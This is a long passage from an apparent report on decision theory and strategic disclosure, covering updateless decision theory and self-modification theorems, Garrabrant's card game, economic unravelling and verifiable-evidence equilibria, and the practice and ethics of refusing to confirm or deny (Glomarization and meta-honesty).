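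Supporters of updatelessness therefore propose a further test: whether an agent who follows a theory would choose in advance to act on it later. Suppose a causal decision theorist could choose her later action before the deal and before Bob forms his view of her. She would choose to hide her card, because choosing then would *cause* Bob to state 1/2. But if she decides after seeing that she holds Low, she will show it. An updateless agent makes the same choice at both times. Yudkowsky and Soares think a correct theory should pass this test, but they report that the philosophers Simon Burgess and James Joyce regard the causal theorist's inconsistency as rational.

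The charge of circularity seems to me to fail when someone is choosing a rule for future cards, or designing an agent who will play with them. She has only the average over both cards to go by, and needs no special theory to prefer hiding. The charge seems to me to succeed when someone first considers the matter while already holding a Low card, because she then needs a reason to follow the rule she would have chosen before seeing it. A requirement to be consistent over time would give her that reason, but it is an extra premise, which Burgess and Joyce reject.

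### When an updateless agent would keep its rule

Demski and colleagues try to prove that updateless agents approve of their own rule. They say that an agent's properties *tile* if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. In their model, a self-modifying act forces the agent's response to some other observation. Each such act has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but modifies nothing. For example, a robot might rewire its own circuits with a soldering iron, or only pretend to. The agent's *effective policy* is what it does once every modification has taken effect.

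Demski and colleagues' first theorem concerns UDT 1.1, the version that chooses a whole policy. It assumes *policy fairness*, meaning that the agent's expected payoff depends only on its effective policy, so self-modification itself brings no reward or penalty. Any policy that includes self-modification can therefore be replaced by one that behaves the same way without it and has the same expected payoff, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions in one calculation and never has to trust a later self.

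Under UDT 1.0, the agent chooses its responses one at a time, without knowing exactly how it will choose elsewhere. The second theorem proves the same conclusion for this agent under an added assumption, *policy coordination*. This assumption requires that if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each response in it also looks at least as good when the agent considers that response alone.

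The card game shows how this can fail. Suppose Alice is certain that she would show both cards, and can rewrite both responses before the deal. Rewriting them would save her 25 cents on average, while pretending to rewrite them would save nothing, so she strictly prefers to modify herself. Demski and colleagues concede that their argument relies too heavily on the coordination assumption, which amounts to the agent's belief that its own decisions are good.

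Their third theorem replaces that assumption with a more detailed account of how the agent reasons about itself. It has five conditions:

- Each self-modifying act changes exactly one response and can't force a further modification.
- Such an act is worth as much as its harmless twin would be if the agent were already going to give the changed response.
- The agent knows that it follows the updateless rule, though it need not know what the rule will output.
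- The agent is certain that the response it will find best elsewhere, considered alone, is also part of the best joint plan.
- The agent expects to do at least as well by leaving that response to its later reasoning as by fixing the best pair of responses now.

The agent doesn't strictly prefer any self-modifying act under these conditions either. Demski and colleagues compare the last condition to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They describe all their results as mathematical sketches and call the limits on self-modification severe.

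Even if the theorems held in full, they would show only that an updateless agent has no reason to stop being updateless, which would not give an Alice who updates a reason to become updateless. The theorems also assume a complete list of the observations an agent might make, and Demski and Garrabrant doubt that a realistic agent could foresee them all.

### Other reasons to hide the card

Alice may not need an unusual decision theory if she has an ordinary reason to keep quiet. A promise would be enough if she made it before the deal, Bob knew of it, and breaking it would cost her more than 25 cents. She would then hide a Low card under any of the five theories. The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum proposes reading the LessWrong theories as theories about commitment, which makes them much less strange. That reading leaves open what Alice should do if she made no commitment, which is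 the case Garrabrant's puzzle is about.

Reputation also gives Alice a reason to hide a Low card when there are later games. If future opponents will hear that she showed a Low card, they will assume her hidden cards are High, and a causal decision theorist can take this disadvantage into account. Garrabrant excludes this reason by having Alice play only once.

Concern for her other possible selves comes closer to the updateless rule. In a footnote, Demski and colleagues suggest thinking of the theory as utilitarianism applied to one's possible selves, since the agent gives up money in one world to increase the total across all of them. Suppose Alice knows her card is Low, and gives her own losses a weight of 1 and those of her High-card self a weight of w. The weighted loss is w if she shows the card and 0.25 + 0.25w if she hides it. Hiding is better when w is above 1/3, so she can care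 less about her other self than about herself and still prefer to hide the card. In counterfactual mugging, a weight of just over 1/100 is enough.

But this calculation treats Bob's reading as varying with Alice's choice, as an evidential or timeless decision theorist would. A causal decision theorist with the same concern would still show the card, because hiding it doesn't *cause* Bob to act differently in the world where she holds High. Concern for the other self therefore replaces the refusal to update, but not the need for a non-causal decision theory. It also makes the disagreement one about values. On this reading, Alice makes no mistake by showing the card if she doesn't care what would have happened to her with a High card.

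Some defenders of evidential theory hope to get better results by giving the agent more self-knowledge. The philosopher Ellery Eells's *tickle defence* answers a standard objection in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Evidential theory seems to imply that an agent should refuse to smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. According to the defence, she can already feel the urge, or "tickle", that the lesion produces. Once she takes the urge into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so she may as well smoke.

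The tickle defence doesn't give Alice a reason to hide her card. If she knows her own motives fully, her choice is no longer evidence about how Bob reads her, so b is fixed and she shows the card for the same reason a causal theorist would. Without the defence, she still shows it, because hiding is evidence that b is 1/2, which would cost her 25 cents, while showing costs nothing. To hide the card, she would have to give weight to the possibility that she holds a different one, which her evidence rules out. The defence doesn't help with that, because it only removes correlations between her act and the world.

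Yudkowsky and Soares describe another problem that self-knowledge doesn't fix. An honest predictor knows whether a house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. He writes to the owner only if either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or there are termites and she won't pay. An evidential theorist who gets the letter pays, even if she understands her own motives perfectly, because paying would mean that the house has no termites.

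If she judged her policy before the letter came, she would see that paying has no effect on whether she has termites and costs her $1,000 whenever the house is sound. Both here and in the card game, conditioning on the observation leads an evidential theorist away from her best policy. She could avoid the mistake by using her earlier probabilities, as Demski and colleagues' version of the updateless rule requires.

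### A card fixed by a digit of pi

Suppose the dealer doesn't shuffle, but gives Alice a High card if some remote digit of pi is odd and a Low card if it is even. Neither player knew the digit when the game began, but Alice has since computed it and found it is even. She could have held High if the deck had been shuffled, but here a High card would contradict arithmetic. The corresponding version of the coin toss is called *logical counterfactual mugging*.

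Standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1. With an ideal reasoner's prior, even an updateless Alice would therefore already know the digit, give High no weight, and show her card. To justify hiding it, she has to reason from what she believed before she knew the digit, and it isn't obvious how far back to go. Hardly anyone would pay Omega over the *first* digit of pi, which most people can't remember not knowing. Going back to the very beginning is no better, because, as Demski and colleagues point out, a reasoner who has had no time to think may believe almost anything, so any commitments it made then would be basically arbitrary.

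They approach the problem through another mugging, in which Omega asks for $10 on heads and may pay $100 on tails. The coin has an unknown bias, and the agent watches several practice tosses. In one version, Omega predicts what she would have done after seeing the same practice tosses. She should then use them to estimate the bias, and pay unless the probability of heads is above 10/11. In the other version, Omega averages over all the practice tosses she might have seen. She should then ignore the ones she did see, treat the coin as fair, and pay. An updateless agent takes account of a piece of information exactly when the predictor does.

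The same principle applies to Alice's information in the card game. If both players can see that nine cards in ten are High, Bob uses that fact when he interprets a hidden card, so Alice should use it too. He can't use the card itself, so she shouldn't let it change her policy. With pi, the answer depends on whether Bob has computed the digit. If he has, there is no secret to keep. If he hasn't, he interprets a hidden card as he would one from a shuffled deck. If Alice then shows her card whenever the digit is even, hiding it when the digit is odd also reveals it. Over many different digits, this policy costs her an average of 50 cents per game, while always hiding the card would cost 25. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat mathematical uncertainty this way, but they don't yet know which conditions on its beliefs would guarantee that it does.

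Some supporters of paying rely on a variant called the *counterfactual prisoner's dilemma*. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and it pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 for certain, and someone who always refuses gains nothing. Yet a causal decision theorist refuses whichever side she sees, because she reasons that paying now could only have helped her had the coin landed the other way. The result is the same if a digit of pi replaces the coin, even though one of the two cases is then impossible.

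This does show that an agent can lose money in the actual world by ignoring what she would have done in another. But she needn't be updateless to avoid the loss. An evidential decision theorist who thinks that her two answers would match will also pay, because paying is then good evidence that she will receive the $10,000. She also collects her reward in the world she is in, while someone who pays after heads in the original mugging never does. A sceptic can therefore pay in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma and still show a Low card, since showing it costs Alice nothing, whatever she would have done with a High card.

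## Sellers, buyers and the meaning of silence

Economists studied people in Alice's position long before Garrabrant described his card game. A seller knows how good her product is and can prove it, perhaps with an audited statement or a laboratory test. She can stay silent, but she can't lie. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under fairly natural conditions, such a seller reveals the product's quality even if it is poor and no law requires her to. Economists call this *unravelling*.

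### How silence unravels

Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth 1, 2, 3 or 4 dollars, and competing buyers pay what they expect it to be worth. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would pay 2.50. Sellers with products worth 3 or 4 dollars can get more by proving it, so they disclose. The remaining silent sellers have products worth 1 or 2 dollars, so buyers now pay them only 1.50. A seller whose product is worth 2 dollars then does better to disclose as well. Buyers can now infer that any silent seller's product is worth 1 dollar, and that is what they pay.

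Buyers who can follow this reasoning pay a silent seller 1 dollar from the start, so these rounds never need to take place. Vague claims don't help the seller either. If she truthfully says her quality is "at least 2", buyers will assume it is exactly 2, since a seller with 3 or 4 would have said so. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) separate two parts of this logic in *From Design to Disclosure*. Full disclosure is an equilibrium because buyers assume the worst about anyone who conceals. It is the only equilibrium because, if buyers couldn't tell sellers of different quality apart, they would pay each seller for the group's average quality, and the best seller would gain by revealing hers.

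The card game has the same structure, with Low as the good quality. If Bob gives hidden cards any chance of being High, Alice shows every Low card, so a hidden card must be High. Bob cannot state a 0 chance of High for hidden cards in equilibrium, because Alice would then hide every High card and he would be wrong about all of them. So Bob learns the card in every perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

Sellers receive 2.50 on average whether all of them disclose or none do, so unravelling only moves money from low-quality sellers to high-quality ones. But Alice's loss is convex, so unravelling raises her average loss from 25 cents to 50.

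### What keeps a seller silent

Real sellers often say nothing about their products, and buyers don't always conclude that those products are bad. One explanation, which Ronald Dye proposed in 1985, is that buyers may not know whether the seller has any evidence to show. Suppose products are equally likely to be good or bad, and half the sellers of good products have no way to prove it. Of 100 sellers, 25 prove that their product is good. The other 75 stay silent, and 25 of them have good products, so a seller's silence lowers the chance that the product is good from 1/2 to 1/3.

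Sellers without proof also let some sellers with proof hide among them. Suppose half the sellers of each of the four qualities have no proof, and sellers of qualities 3 and 4 disclose whenever they can. The silent group then contains the half of them without proof and everyone with quality 1 or 2, so its average quality is about 2.17. A seller who could prove that her quality is 2 therefore stays silent, and buyers can't tell her apart from a seller without proof.

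The same uncertainty would help Alice. If her card were in a locked box on half the deals, and Bob couldn't tell which, she could show a Low card whenever possible and lose an average of 33 cents instead of 50, the same as under the policy of showing half her Low cards. This takes no commitment or unusual decision theory, because on half the deals she has no choice to make. If the box were always locked, and Bob knew it, she would lose only 25 cents.

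Proof may also cost money, an obstacle that Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia studied in the early 1980s. If a certificate costs 60 cents in the example with four qualities, sellers of qualities 3 and 4 still buy one, which lowers the price buyers pay a silent seller to $1.50. A seller of quality 2 would keep only $1.40 after paying for a certificate, so she stays silent and unravelling stops. But if buyers already believe that silence means quality 1, she would get only $1 by staying silent, so she buys the certificate. The same cost can therefore lead to either outcome, depending on what buyers believe at the start.

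Finally, buyers may be naive. Suppose three buyers in four draw no conclusion from silence and always pay a silent seller 2.50, while the fourth interprets silence correctly. Once sellers of quality 3 and 4 have disclosed, a silent seller gets 1.50 from the fourth buyer and 2.25 on average, so a seller of quality 2 would lose by disclosing.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a simple laboratory game between a sender and a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. Participants also stated their beliefs, and how much a sender withheld was strongly related to how she expected receivers to act. These expectations were accurate on average, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of missing information unless they got repeated feedback.

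This suggests that the senders had judged their audience correctly, rather than simply failing to follow the chain of reasoning to its end. Withholding bad news from such an audience can benefit the sender. How far the finding extends depends partly on feedback. A company that sells to the same customers every week may face buyers who have learned what silence means, whereas someone dealing with a stranger once may be more like Alice facing a naive Bob.

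### A buyer who does not want to be known

In the cases so far, every group of silent people has included someone who wanted to break their silence, but a customer facing a monopolist doesn't want to. Suppose only she knows how much she values the product, and her value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 dollar. The seller names a price, and she takes it or leaves it. Her surplus is her value minus the price if she buys, and zero if she doesn't.

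If the seller knows the buyer's value, he charges exactly that and she gains nothing. If he knows nothing about it, a price of p dollars sells with probability 1 − p, so he maximises his expected revenue, p(1 − p), by charging 50 cents. She then buys half the time and gains 25 cents on average when she does, so her expected gain is 12.5 cents. His is 25 cents. The remaining 12.5 cents of her 50-cent average value is lost, because buyers with values under 50 cents go without a product that costs him nothing to supply.

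The buyer could gain by telling the seller something that lowers his price when her value is low, as long as it doesn't reveal too much when her value is high. Whether she can do this depends on what she can prove. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (2019) compares two kinds of evidence. With "simple" evidence, she can prove her exact value or nothing. With "rich" evidence, she can also prove that her value lies in some range.

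Simple evidence never helps the buyer. Proving her exact value leaves her with no surplus, so she would stay silent whenever the price for silent buyers was below her value. If that price were under 50 cents, every buyer with a higher value would stay silent, and the seller would do better to raise it to 50 cents. The buyer's average surplus therefore can't exceed 12.5 cents.

With rich evidence, the buyer can show whether her value lies between 50 cents and a dollar, between 25 and 50 cents, between 12.5 and 25 cents, and so on, with each range half as wide as the last. The seller's best price in each range is its lowest value, because a higher price would lose too many sales. At that price she always buys, and she gains half the width of her range on average. Weighted by the chance that her value falls in each range, these gains add up to 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/128 + …, or 1/6 of a dollar. *Voluntary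 Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* calls this equilibrium "Zeno's Partition".

| What the seller learns | His price | Buyer's average surplus | Seller's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her exact value | Her value | 0 | 1/2 |
| Nothing | 50 cents | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Her range in Zeno's partition | The bottom of the range | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| The best partial disclosure for her | The lowest value in her group | 1/4 | 1/4 |

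Disclosure can bring the buyer at most 25 cents on average, because she and the seller share at most 50 cents and he can always secure 25 by ignoring what she tells him and charging 50 cents. Dirk Bergemann, Benjamin Brooks and Stephen Morris showed in 2015 that buyers can reach this limit if someone who knows their values sorts them into groups. Each group mixes low values with just enough high ones that the seller would earn the same by charging either 50 cents or the lowest value in the group. In a group whose lowest value is 25 cents, for example, half the buyers must have values of 50 cents or more.

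Their scheme takes buyers as already sorted into groups, so no buyer chooses her own. Bergemann and Morris later warned against taking this too literally, because an individual buyer would have no incentive to tell the sorter her true value. In this report's terms, 1/4 is the buyer's commitment payoff, and their warning means she may not reach it by interim choice.

### When evidence can replace commitment

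Ali and colleagues prove that she can, or can at least come as close as she likes. Their theorem covers games in which a sender may make any true statement about her type, however vague, and a receiver then chooses an action. It has three assumptions:

- No type of sender strictly gains from being fully known, compared with any other belief the receiver might have that doesn't rule her out.
- Every statement has a worst-case type, meaning a type that could truthfully make it and that none of the others who could make it would gain from being taken for.
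- The prior is continuous, so that no single type has positive probability, and the receiver's payoff and best responses also behave smoothly enough that a slight change in his belief can break a tie in the desired direction.

If all three assumptions hold, the disclosure game has perfect Bayesian equilibria with average payoffs arbitrarily close to any pair that some way of informing the receiver could produce. The monopolist's customer meets the assumptions. If the seller knows her value exactly, her payoff is zero, the lowest it can ever be, and the worst-case type for any statement is the buyer with the highest value consistent with it.

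The difficulty is that a committed sender may want one type to act at random. Suppose that half the buyers value the product at 1 dollar and the other half at 3. A seller who learns nothing charges 3, and the buyers gain nothing. A buyer who could commit in advance would stay silent if her value was 1. If it was 3, she would toss a coin and prove her value only on heads. One silent buyer in three would then have the higher value, so the seller would earn an average of 1 dollar per silent buyer whether he charged 1 or 3. If he charged 1, the buyer's average surplus would be 50 cents.

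This plan fails without a binding commitment. A buyer with a value of 3 who tosses heads would give up a 2-dollar gain by proving her value, so she stays silent. Everyone is then silent, and the price goes back to 3. Ali and colleagues use an example like this to show that their theorem can fail when there are only two types.

But now suppose that the values differ slightly. Ten run from 1.000 to 1.009 dollars and ten from 3.000 to 3.009, all equally likely. Take the ten lower values and the five upper values whose last digit is 4 or less, and suppose that every buyer with one of these fifteen values says only that hers is among them. One in three of these buyers has a value near 3, so the seller is again willing to charge 1 dollar. A buyer with a value of 3.007 would like to say the same, but it would be false, and she can't misreport her value. If she says nothing, the seller assumes that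 her value is 3.009 and charges that. The last digit now decides which of the upper buyers get the lower price, as the coin did before. The buyers' average surplus is about 50 cents, with no commitment from anyone.

Ali and colleagues show more generally that any division of types into finitely many groups can occur in equilibrium if it is *partitional*, meaning that almost no type belongs to more than one group. The proof follows the same plan. Each type names her own group and can't truthfully name another. If she makes an unexpected statement, the receiver assumes that she is that statement's worst-case type. By the second assumption, she then gets no more than she would if her type were fully known. By the first assumption, that is no more than she already gets in her group.

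Ali and colleagues show in three steps that partitional divisions can imitate all others. Each step changes the average payoffs by less than a third of the allowed margin. First, they adjust each group's composition slightly so that the receiver has no tie to break. Then they merge groups that are nearly alike until finitely many remain. Finally, they cut the range of types into tiny pieces and assign each piece to a single group, in the right proportions, so that a type's last digit replaces the coin. This last step also works for a finite list of types, as long as each one is improbable enough.

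The theorem compares averages over all types, so an individual type may do better or worse under the imitation than under the original. It also requires a buyer to prove that her value belongs to some unusual set of numbers without proving which one it is, and few real documents would let her do that. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that an intermediary might have to create such evidence. If buyers could only make unverifiable claims, the seller would ignore them and charge 50 cents.

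A more serious limitation is that the good equilibrium is one of very many. The monopoly game also has one in which every buyer reveals her exact value, because the seller assumes that any buyer who doesn't has the highest possible value. Buyers then get zero surplus, compared with 1/8 on average if disclosure were impossible.

One way to narrow down the equilibria is to assume that people tell the whole truth when they have nothing to lose. Ali and colleagues find that this assumption rules out the equilibria in which some buyers go without the product, but the buyer's share can still be anything from almost nothing to almost 1/4.

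The same question arises in insurance. In 2008 the United States Congress prohibited health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results, partly out of concern that a right to disclose would become an obligation in practice. Ali and colleagues show that when customers can make partial statements about their risk, some equilibria let them do nearly as well as under the best disclosure policy they could have committed to, while others force them to reveal everything. The outcome depends on the conventions that insurers and customers settle on, which regulators may be able to influence.

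Alice can't use the theorem, because her game breaks the first assumption. A Low card costs her nothing if Bob knows it and 25 cents if he is unsure, so one of her types gains from being fully known. The second assumption holds, since nobody gains from being taken for the holder of a High card. Her prior isn't continuous, because there are only two cards, but making it continuous wouldn't help her. Suppose her card carried any number from 0 to 1 with equal probability, Bob had to estimate it, and she lost the square of his estimate in dollars. She would lose 25 cents on average by hiding every card and 33 cents by disclosing every card, but Ali and colleagues show that full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome in a game of this form.

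Like Alice, the customer has a secret and faces someone who draws conclusions from her silence. But the customer never wants to speak up alone, so an observer who assumes the worst about unexpected statements is enough to keep her to the plan. That threat doesn't work on someone holding a Low card, because showing the card leaves Bob with nothing to be suspicious about.

### Observers with few responses

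A sender can sometimes reach her commitment payoff even when the first assumption fails. Grossman and Milgrom's argument also depends on a receiver who can respond to every small improvement in his opinion. If a shopper only decides whether to buy, the seller of an excellent product gains nothing by distinguishing it from merely decent ones, as long as he would buy without knowing which kind it is. Similarly, suppose Bob could state only 0 or 1 and wanted to be as close as possible to the truth. If two cards in three were Low, he would state 0 for a hidden card, and Alice would lose nothing by hiding every card.

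*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) studies a receiver who chooses from a finite list of actions and a sender who ranks those actions the same way whatever her type. An outcome gives the probability of each action for each type. An equilibrium outcome must be *obedient*, meaning that the receiver is willing to take the actions it assigns him, and *incentive-compatible*, which here means that each type gets at least what she would get by revealing her type. Titova and Zhang prove that the sender can reach her commitment payoff exactly when some commitment-optimal outcome is both incentive-compatible and *deterministic*, so that each type leads to one action with certainty.

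Such an outcome always exists when the receiver has two actions and types vary continuously, but it may not exist with finitely many types. It does not exist for Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, who wins convictions in 60 per cent of cases by incriminating 3/7 of the innocent defendants. If he learns the truth before choosing what to present, he will want to present the incriminating message against every innocent defendant, since he strictly prefers a conviction. The judge would then stop convicting on that message, and the prosecutor would win convictions only against the 30 per cent of defendants who are guilty.

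The prosecutor has the same problem as the buyer with a coin, and finer distinctions between cases solve it in the same way. Titova and Zhang show that with two actions, the shortfall from the commitment payoff becomes negligible as each type becomes improbable. Chance can also separate the cases. If innocent defendants left ambiguous evidence three times in seven, and guilty ones always did, the prosecutor could present that evidence whenever it existed, but couldn't manufacture it otherwise, and he would get his 60 per cent. Titova and Zhang prove a general result of this kind for games where luck determines which statements the sender can make.

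With three or more actions, commitment can be valuable even if types vary continuously. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a seller whose product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The buyer buys the product with an add-on if he expects quality of at least 3/4, the product alone if he expects between 1/2 and 3/4, and nothing otherwise. The seller earns 1 on the bundle and p on the product alone.

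If p is 0, only the bundle matters. The seller's best policy is to pool all qualities above 1/2, which average exactly 3/4, so the buyer takes the bundle half the time, compared with a quarter of the time under full disclosure. No seller gains by departing from this policy, because those above 1/2 already sell the bundle and those below couldn't sell it by revealing their quality.

If p is 0.5, the best policy is stranger. Sellers with qualities above 11/16 pool with a small group between 1/4 and 5/16. Together they average 3/4, which is high enough to sell the bundle despite the few poor sellers. Those between 5/16 and 11/16 average 1/2 and sell the product alone. This policy is also an equilibrium, because the best seller in the middle group has quality 11/16, which is too low to sell the bundle even if she proves it.

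At p = 0.6 the product alone is more profitable, and a committed seller would extend the middle group up to 53/64, or about 0.83. But a seller in that group with quality above 3/4 would instead prove her quality and sell the bundle, so the policy fails. In the best equilibrium the middle group stops at 3/4. Shishkin and colleagues generalise from this example. The sender can attain the commitment payoff if her payoff rises steeply enough toward the receiver's highest actions, so that she has little reason to have good types induce a middling action instead.

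At p = 0.6, the seller loses little by being unable to commit to a policy. She would average 0.6125 with commitment, and she gets about 0.609 in her best equilibrium. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, but it gives her only 0.40, and Shishkin and colleagues show that other equilibria yield every profit between 0.40 and that of the best equilibrium. A seller in this market should therefore care much more about how buyers interpret vague statements than about whether she can commit.

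## Refusing to confirm or deny

A seller with an excellent product gains by proving its quality, so buyers can take a seller's silence as a sign of a poorer product. An organisation that answers many questions can prevent this kind of inference by ordering its staff to give the same reply whether or not there is anything to hide. Replying that one can neither confirm nor deny something is called *Glomarization*, after a ship.

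### The ship and the lawsuit

In 1968 the Soviet submarine K-129 sank in the Pacific. It carried three nuclear-armed missiles, according to *Project AZORIAN*, the CIA's own account of its attempt to recover the wreck. As cover, the billionaire Howard Hughes announced that the ship being built for the salvage would mine the ocean floor. The ship, the Hughes Glomar Explorer, began the salvage in June 1974. Reporters learned of the operation after burglars robbed Hughes's offices. The CIA persuaded many editors to hold the story, but a columnist broke it in March 1975.

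Harriet Phillippi, a Washington correspondent for *Rolling Stone*, then asked the CIA for its records of these attempts to keep the press quiet. The Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to release records on request unless an exemption applies. An agency that withholds a record usually admits that the record exists, but here the admission would have linked the CIA to the ship. The agency replied that government involvement "can neither be confirmed nor denied".

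Phillippi sued. In *Harriet Ann Phillippi, Appellant, v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington compared her request to one for a document that reads either "Yes, we have records" or "No, we do not". The court reversed a lower court's ruling for the agency and required the CIA to explain its refusal publicly, in as much detail as possible, before showing secret evidence to a judge. It didn't decide whether the CIA could legally withhold the answer. In May 1977 the new Carter administration admitted to having 154 documents. It released 16 in full and 134 with deletions, and withheld four.

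Phillippi sued for the rest and lost. The D.C. Circuit's *Phillippi v. Cent. Intelligence Agency* (1981) considers the possibility that the submarine story was also a cover, prepared in case the mining story failed. If the CIA confirmed true stories and refused to discuss false ones, foreign analysts could tell them apart, so the agency has reason to treat them all alike. The court added that even if the CIA had no secrets left about the ship, it might have good reason to conceal that.

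Agencies now also use the Glomar response to protect privacy, for example when someone asks whether the police have investigated a named person. The Office of Government Information Services' *NCND/Glomar* (2024), a guide for people who request records, explains that an agency ordinarily doesn't search its files before giving this reply. An official who hasn't seen the files can't let their contents influence her answer. For the same reason, Alice in the card game would do better to play without looking at her card.

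Exceptions make refusing to confirm or deny harder, because a reply that depends on what is in a file can reveal something about it. The Department of Justice's *Privacy "Glomarization"* (1986) told agencies to search law enforcement files before refusing, because the person might be dead, the government might already have acknowledged the investigation, or the public interest might outweigh the person's privacy.

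### How much suspicion a refusal leaves

The Department of Justice also gave an example of how a refusal can fail. If an agency answers nine requests with "no records" and then refuses to confirm or deny that it has records for the tenth, it has disclosed that those records exist.

Suppose that a share g of people have a secret and always refuse to answer, and a share r of the others refuse too. By Bayes' rule, the probability that someone who refuses has a secret is

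g / (g + (1 − g)r).

Suppose 50 people in 1,000 have a secret, so g is 5 per cent, and all 50 refuse to answer. If r is also 5 per cent, about 48 of the other 950 refuse too, so roughly half of those who refuse have a secret.

| Share of people without a secret who refuse (r) | Probability that someone who refuses has a secret |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 50% | 9.5% |
| 80% | 6.2% |
| 100% | 5% |

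The first few harmless refusals reduce suspicion the most. Raising r from 0 to 5 per cent cuts suspicion by 49 percentage points, while raising it from 50 to 100 per cent cuts it by only 4.5. How many are enough depends on what the observer would do at each level of suspicion. To keep suspicion below 10 per cent, just over 47 per cent of people without a secret have to refuse.

*Glomarization FAQ* (2023), an online essay by someone who tries to live by such a policy, suggests that a person who robs banks on 1 per cent of days could refuse to account for 2 per cent of days, or 10 per cent to be safer. If these are shares of all days, a refusal implies a 50 or 10 per cent chance that the person robbed a bank that day. A detective would probably investigate in either case.

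Refusing to answer makes people with nothing to hide worse off. They would be under no suspicion if they answered, but by refusing they accept a suspicion of at least 5 per cent. Like Alice with a Low card, each of them would do better at the interim stage to speak. An agency can solve this problem by ordering its officials to refuse. An individual has to keep refusing even when she has no secret, for the benefit of her counterfactual selves who do.

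Under updateless decision theory, an agent would refuse to confirm or deny even when she has nothing to hide, but *Glomarization FAQ* gives a more ordinary reason to do so. She may someday have something to conceal, and if she starts refusing only then, the change in her behaviour will reveal that she does.

### Whether a person can live by it

*Meta-Honesty* (Yudkowsky, 2018) argues that nobody can consistently refuse to confirm or deny. Suppose a friend asks Yudkowsky what he did last night, when he was helping a fugitive marijuana seller hide from federal agents. If he has answered this question on other days but refuses now, he reveals that something happened. To avoid this, he would also have had to refuse on every ordinary day, because he could have been hiding a fugitive then. Almost any question could have an answer he would need to hide in some possible situation, so he would have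 to refuse to answer almost all of them.

The federal agents would also not know about his habit of refusing, so in the formula they would use the r of people in general, which is low, no matter how high his own is.

Yudkowsky thinks refusing to answer works for some questions, such as whether a submarine carries nuclear weapons or whether he wrote a story that doesn't have his name on it. People understand why someone would have a fixed policy of not answering these. For cases like the fugitive, he proposes *meta-honesty*. Someone who follows this code lies only when an unusually honest person would and, if asked, tells the truth about when she would lie. In return, people who ask about her rules should try not to expose a particular secret.

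For example, suppose that in 1,000 evenings a man spends 900 at home, 80 at the cinema, 15 on dates he has promised to keep secret and five hiding fugitives. If asked about a fugitive, he would lie and say he was at home, but about a date he would only say that he can't tell. He therefore says "I was at home" on 905 evenings. A friend who knows these rules and hears this answer can rule out the cinema and a date. The probability that he was hiding someone rises only from 0.5 to 0.55 per cent, so the lie conceals even the existence of a secret. If he says he can't tell her, she learns that he has a secret, though not one serious enough for him to lie about.

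The friend knows the man's policy and still can't tell which of the 905 evenings this was. Yudkowsky admits that this is still deception, because she won't keep every rare possibility in mind when she hears an ordinary answer. He thinks each lie should be defensible even to someone who has never heard of meta-honesty, and he warns against reading the code as permission to lie freely and admit it on request. Answering questions about the code can also reveal information. Asked whether he would lie to hide it if he had robbed a bank during a mental breakdown, he says that he would have to stop and think, and that the questioner would learn something about him from the pause.

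*Consistent Glomarization should be feasible*, a reply on LessWrong, proposes a way to keep secrets without lying at all. If a friend asks a woman whether she got to sleep early, she can answer, "Either I did, or I don't want to tell you what I did." The second half makes the sentence true on nights when she has a secret. If she adds it to every answer about her life, its presence reveals nothing.

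Suppose that over 100 nights she goes to bed early on 90, watches a film on five and does something secret on the other five. She mentions the films, and gives the bed answer on the remaining 95 nights. When she gives that answer, her friend can be about 95 per cent sure that she went to bed early. He would be just as sure if she simply claimed to have gone to bed early on all 95 nights and he knew that five of those claims were lies. The extra words therefore don't reduce her privacy, and if he later learns that she was out at midnight, he won't have caught her in a lie.

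Saying "or I don't want to tell you what I did" leaves open why she doesn't want to tell her friend. If she had said "or I did something I don't want to tell you about", and he then learned she was out, he could conclude that she had done something dubious.

The reply suggests that close friends could agree to treat every statement as if it had this ending, so nobody would need to say it aloud. The method then comes close to meta-honesty. She tells a friend "I went to bed early" when she didn't, and the friend knows that she sometimes does this. The two codes differ because her friend has agreed to the convention in advance.

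A LessWrong reference page also limits how often a person must refuse. It defines consistent Glomarization as refusing to answer when the asker should assign a high enough probability to counterfactual versions of the person who wouldn't want to answer honestly. In its example, a lawyer asks a witness whether she slept with a certain man in New York, then in Chicago, then in Miami. She refuses to answer about New York and Chicago but says no about Miami, which suggests that both withheld answers were yes. If the lawyer had similar grounds for suspicion about each city, the definition requires her to refuse all three times. She can still answer questions when she is unlikely to have anything to hide, such as what she had for breakfast.

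This rule prevents leakage because it depends on what the asker knows rather than on the true answer. But it doesn't help Yudkowsky with a friend who gives almost no weight to the possibility that he is hiding a fugitive. Under the rule, Yudkowsky has to answer this friend, and any honest answer would expose the fugitive.

*Glomarization FAQ* recommends deciding whether to refuse a question by comparing what a person would gain or lose by answering it under each possible true answer. When police ask about a crime, a guilty person could lose far more by answering than an innocent one would gain, so both should refuse. A lottery winner who has to give an address to collect $1,000,000 should give it, even if they would have preferred to keep it private had they lived in a country whose residents can't claim the prize.

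If exposure would harm someone with a secret 100 times as much as a refusal harms someone without one, refusing is worthwhile on average only when the chance of a secret is above 1 in 101. This calculation ignores the suspicion that a refusal leaves, which would raise the threshold somewhat.

### Privacy, honesty and ordinary conversation

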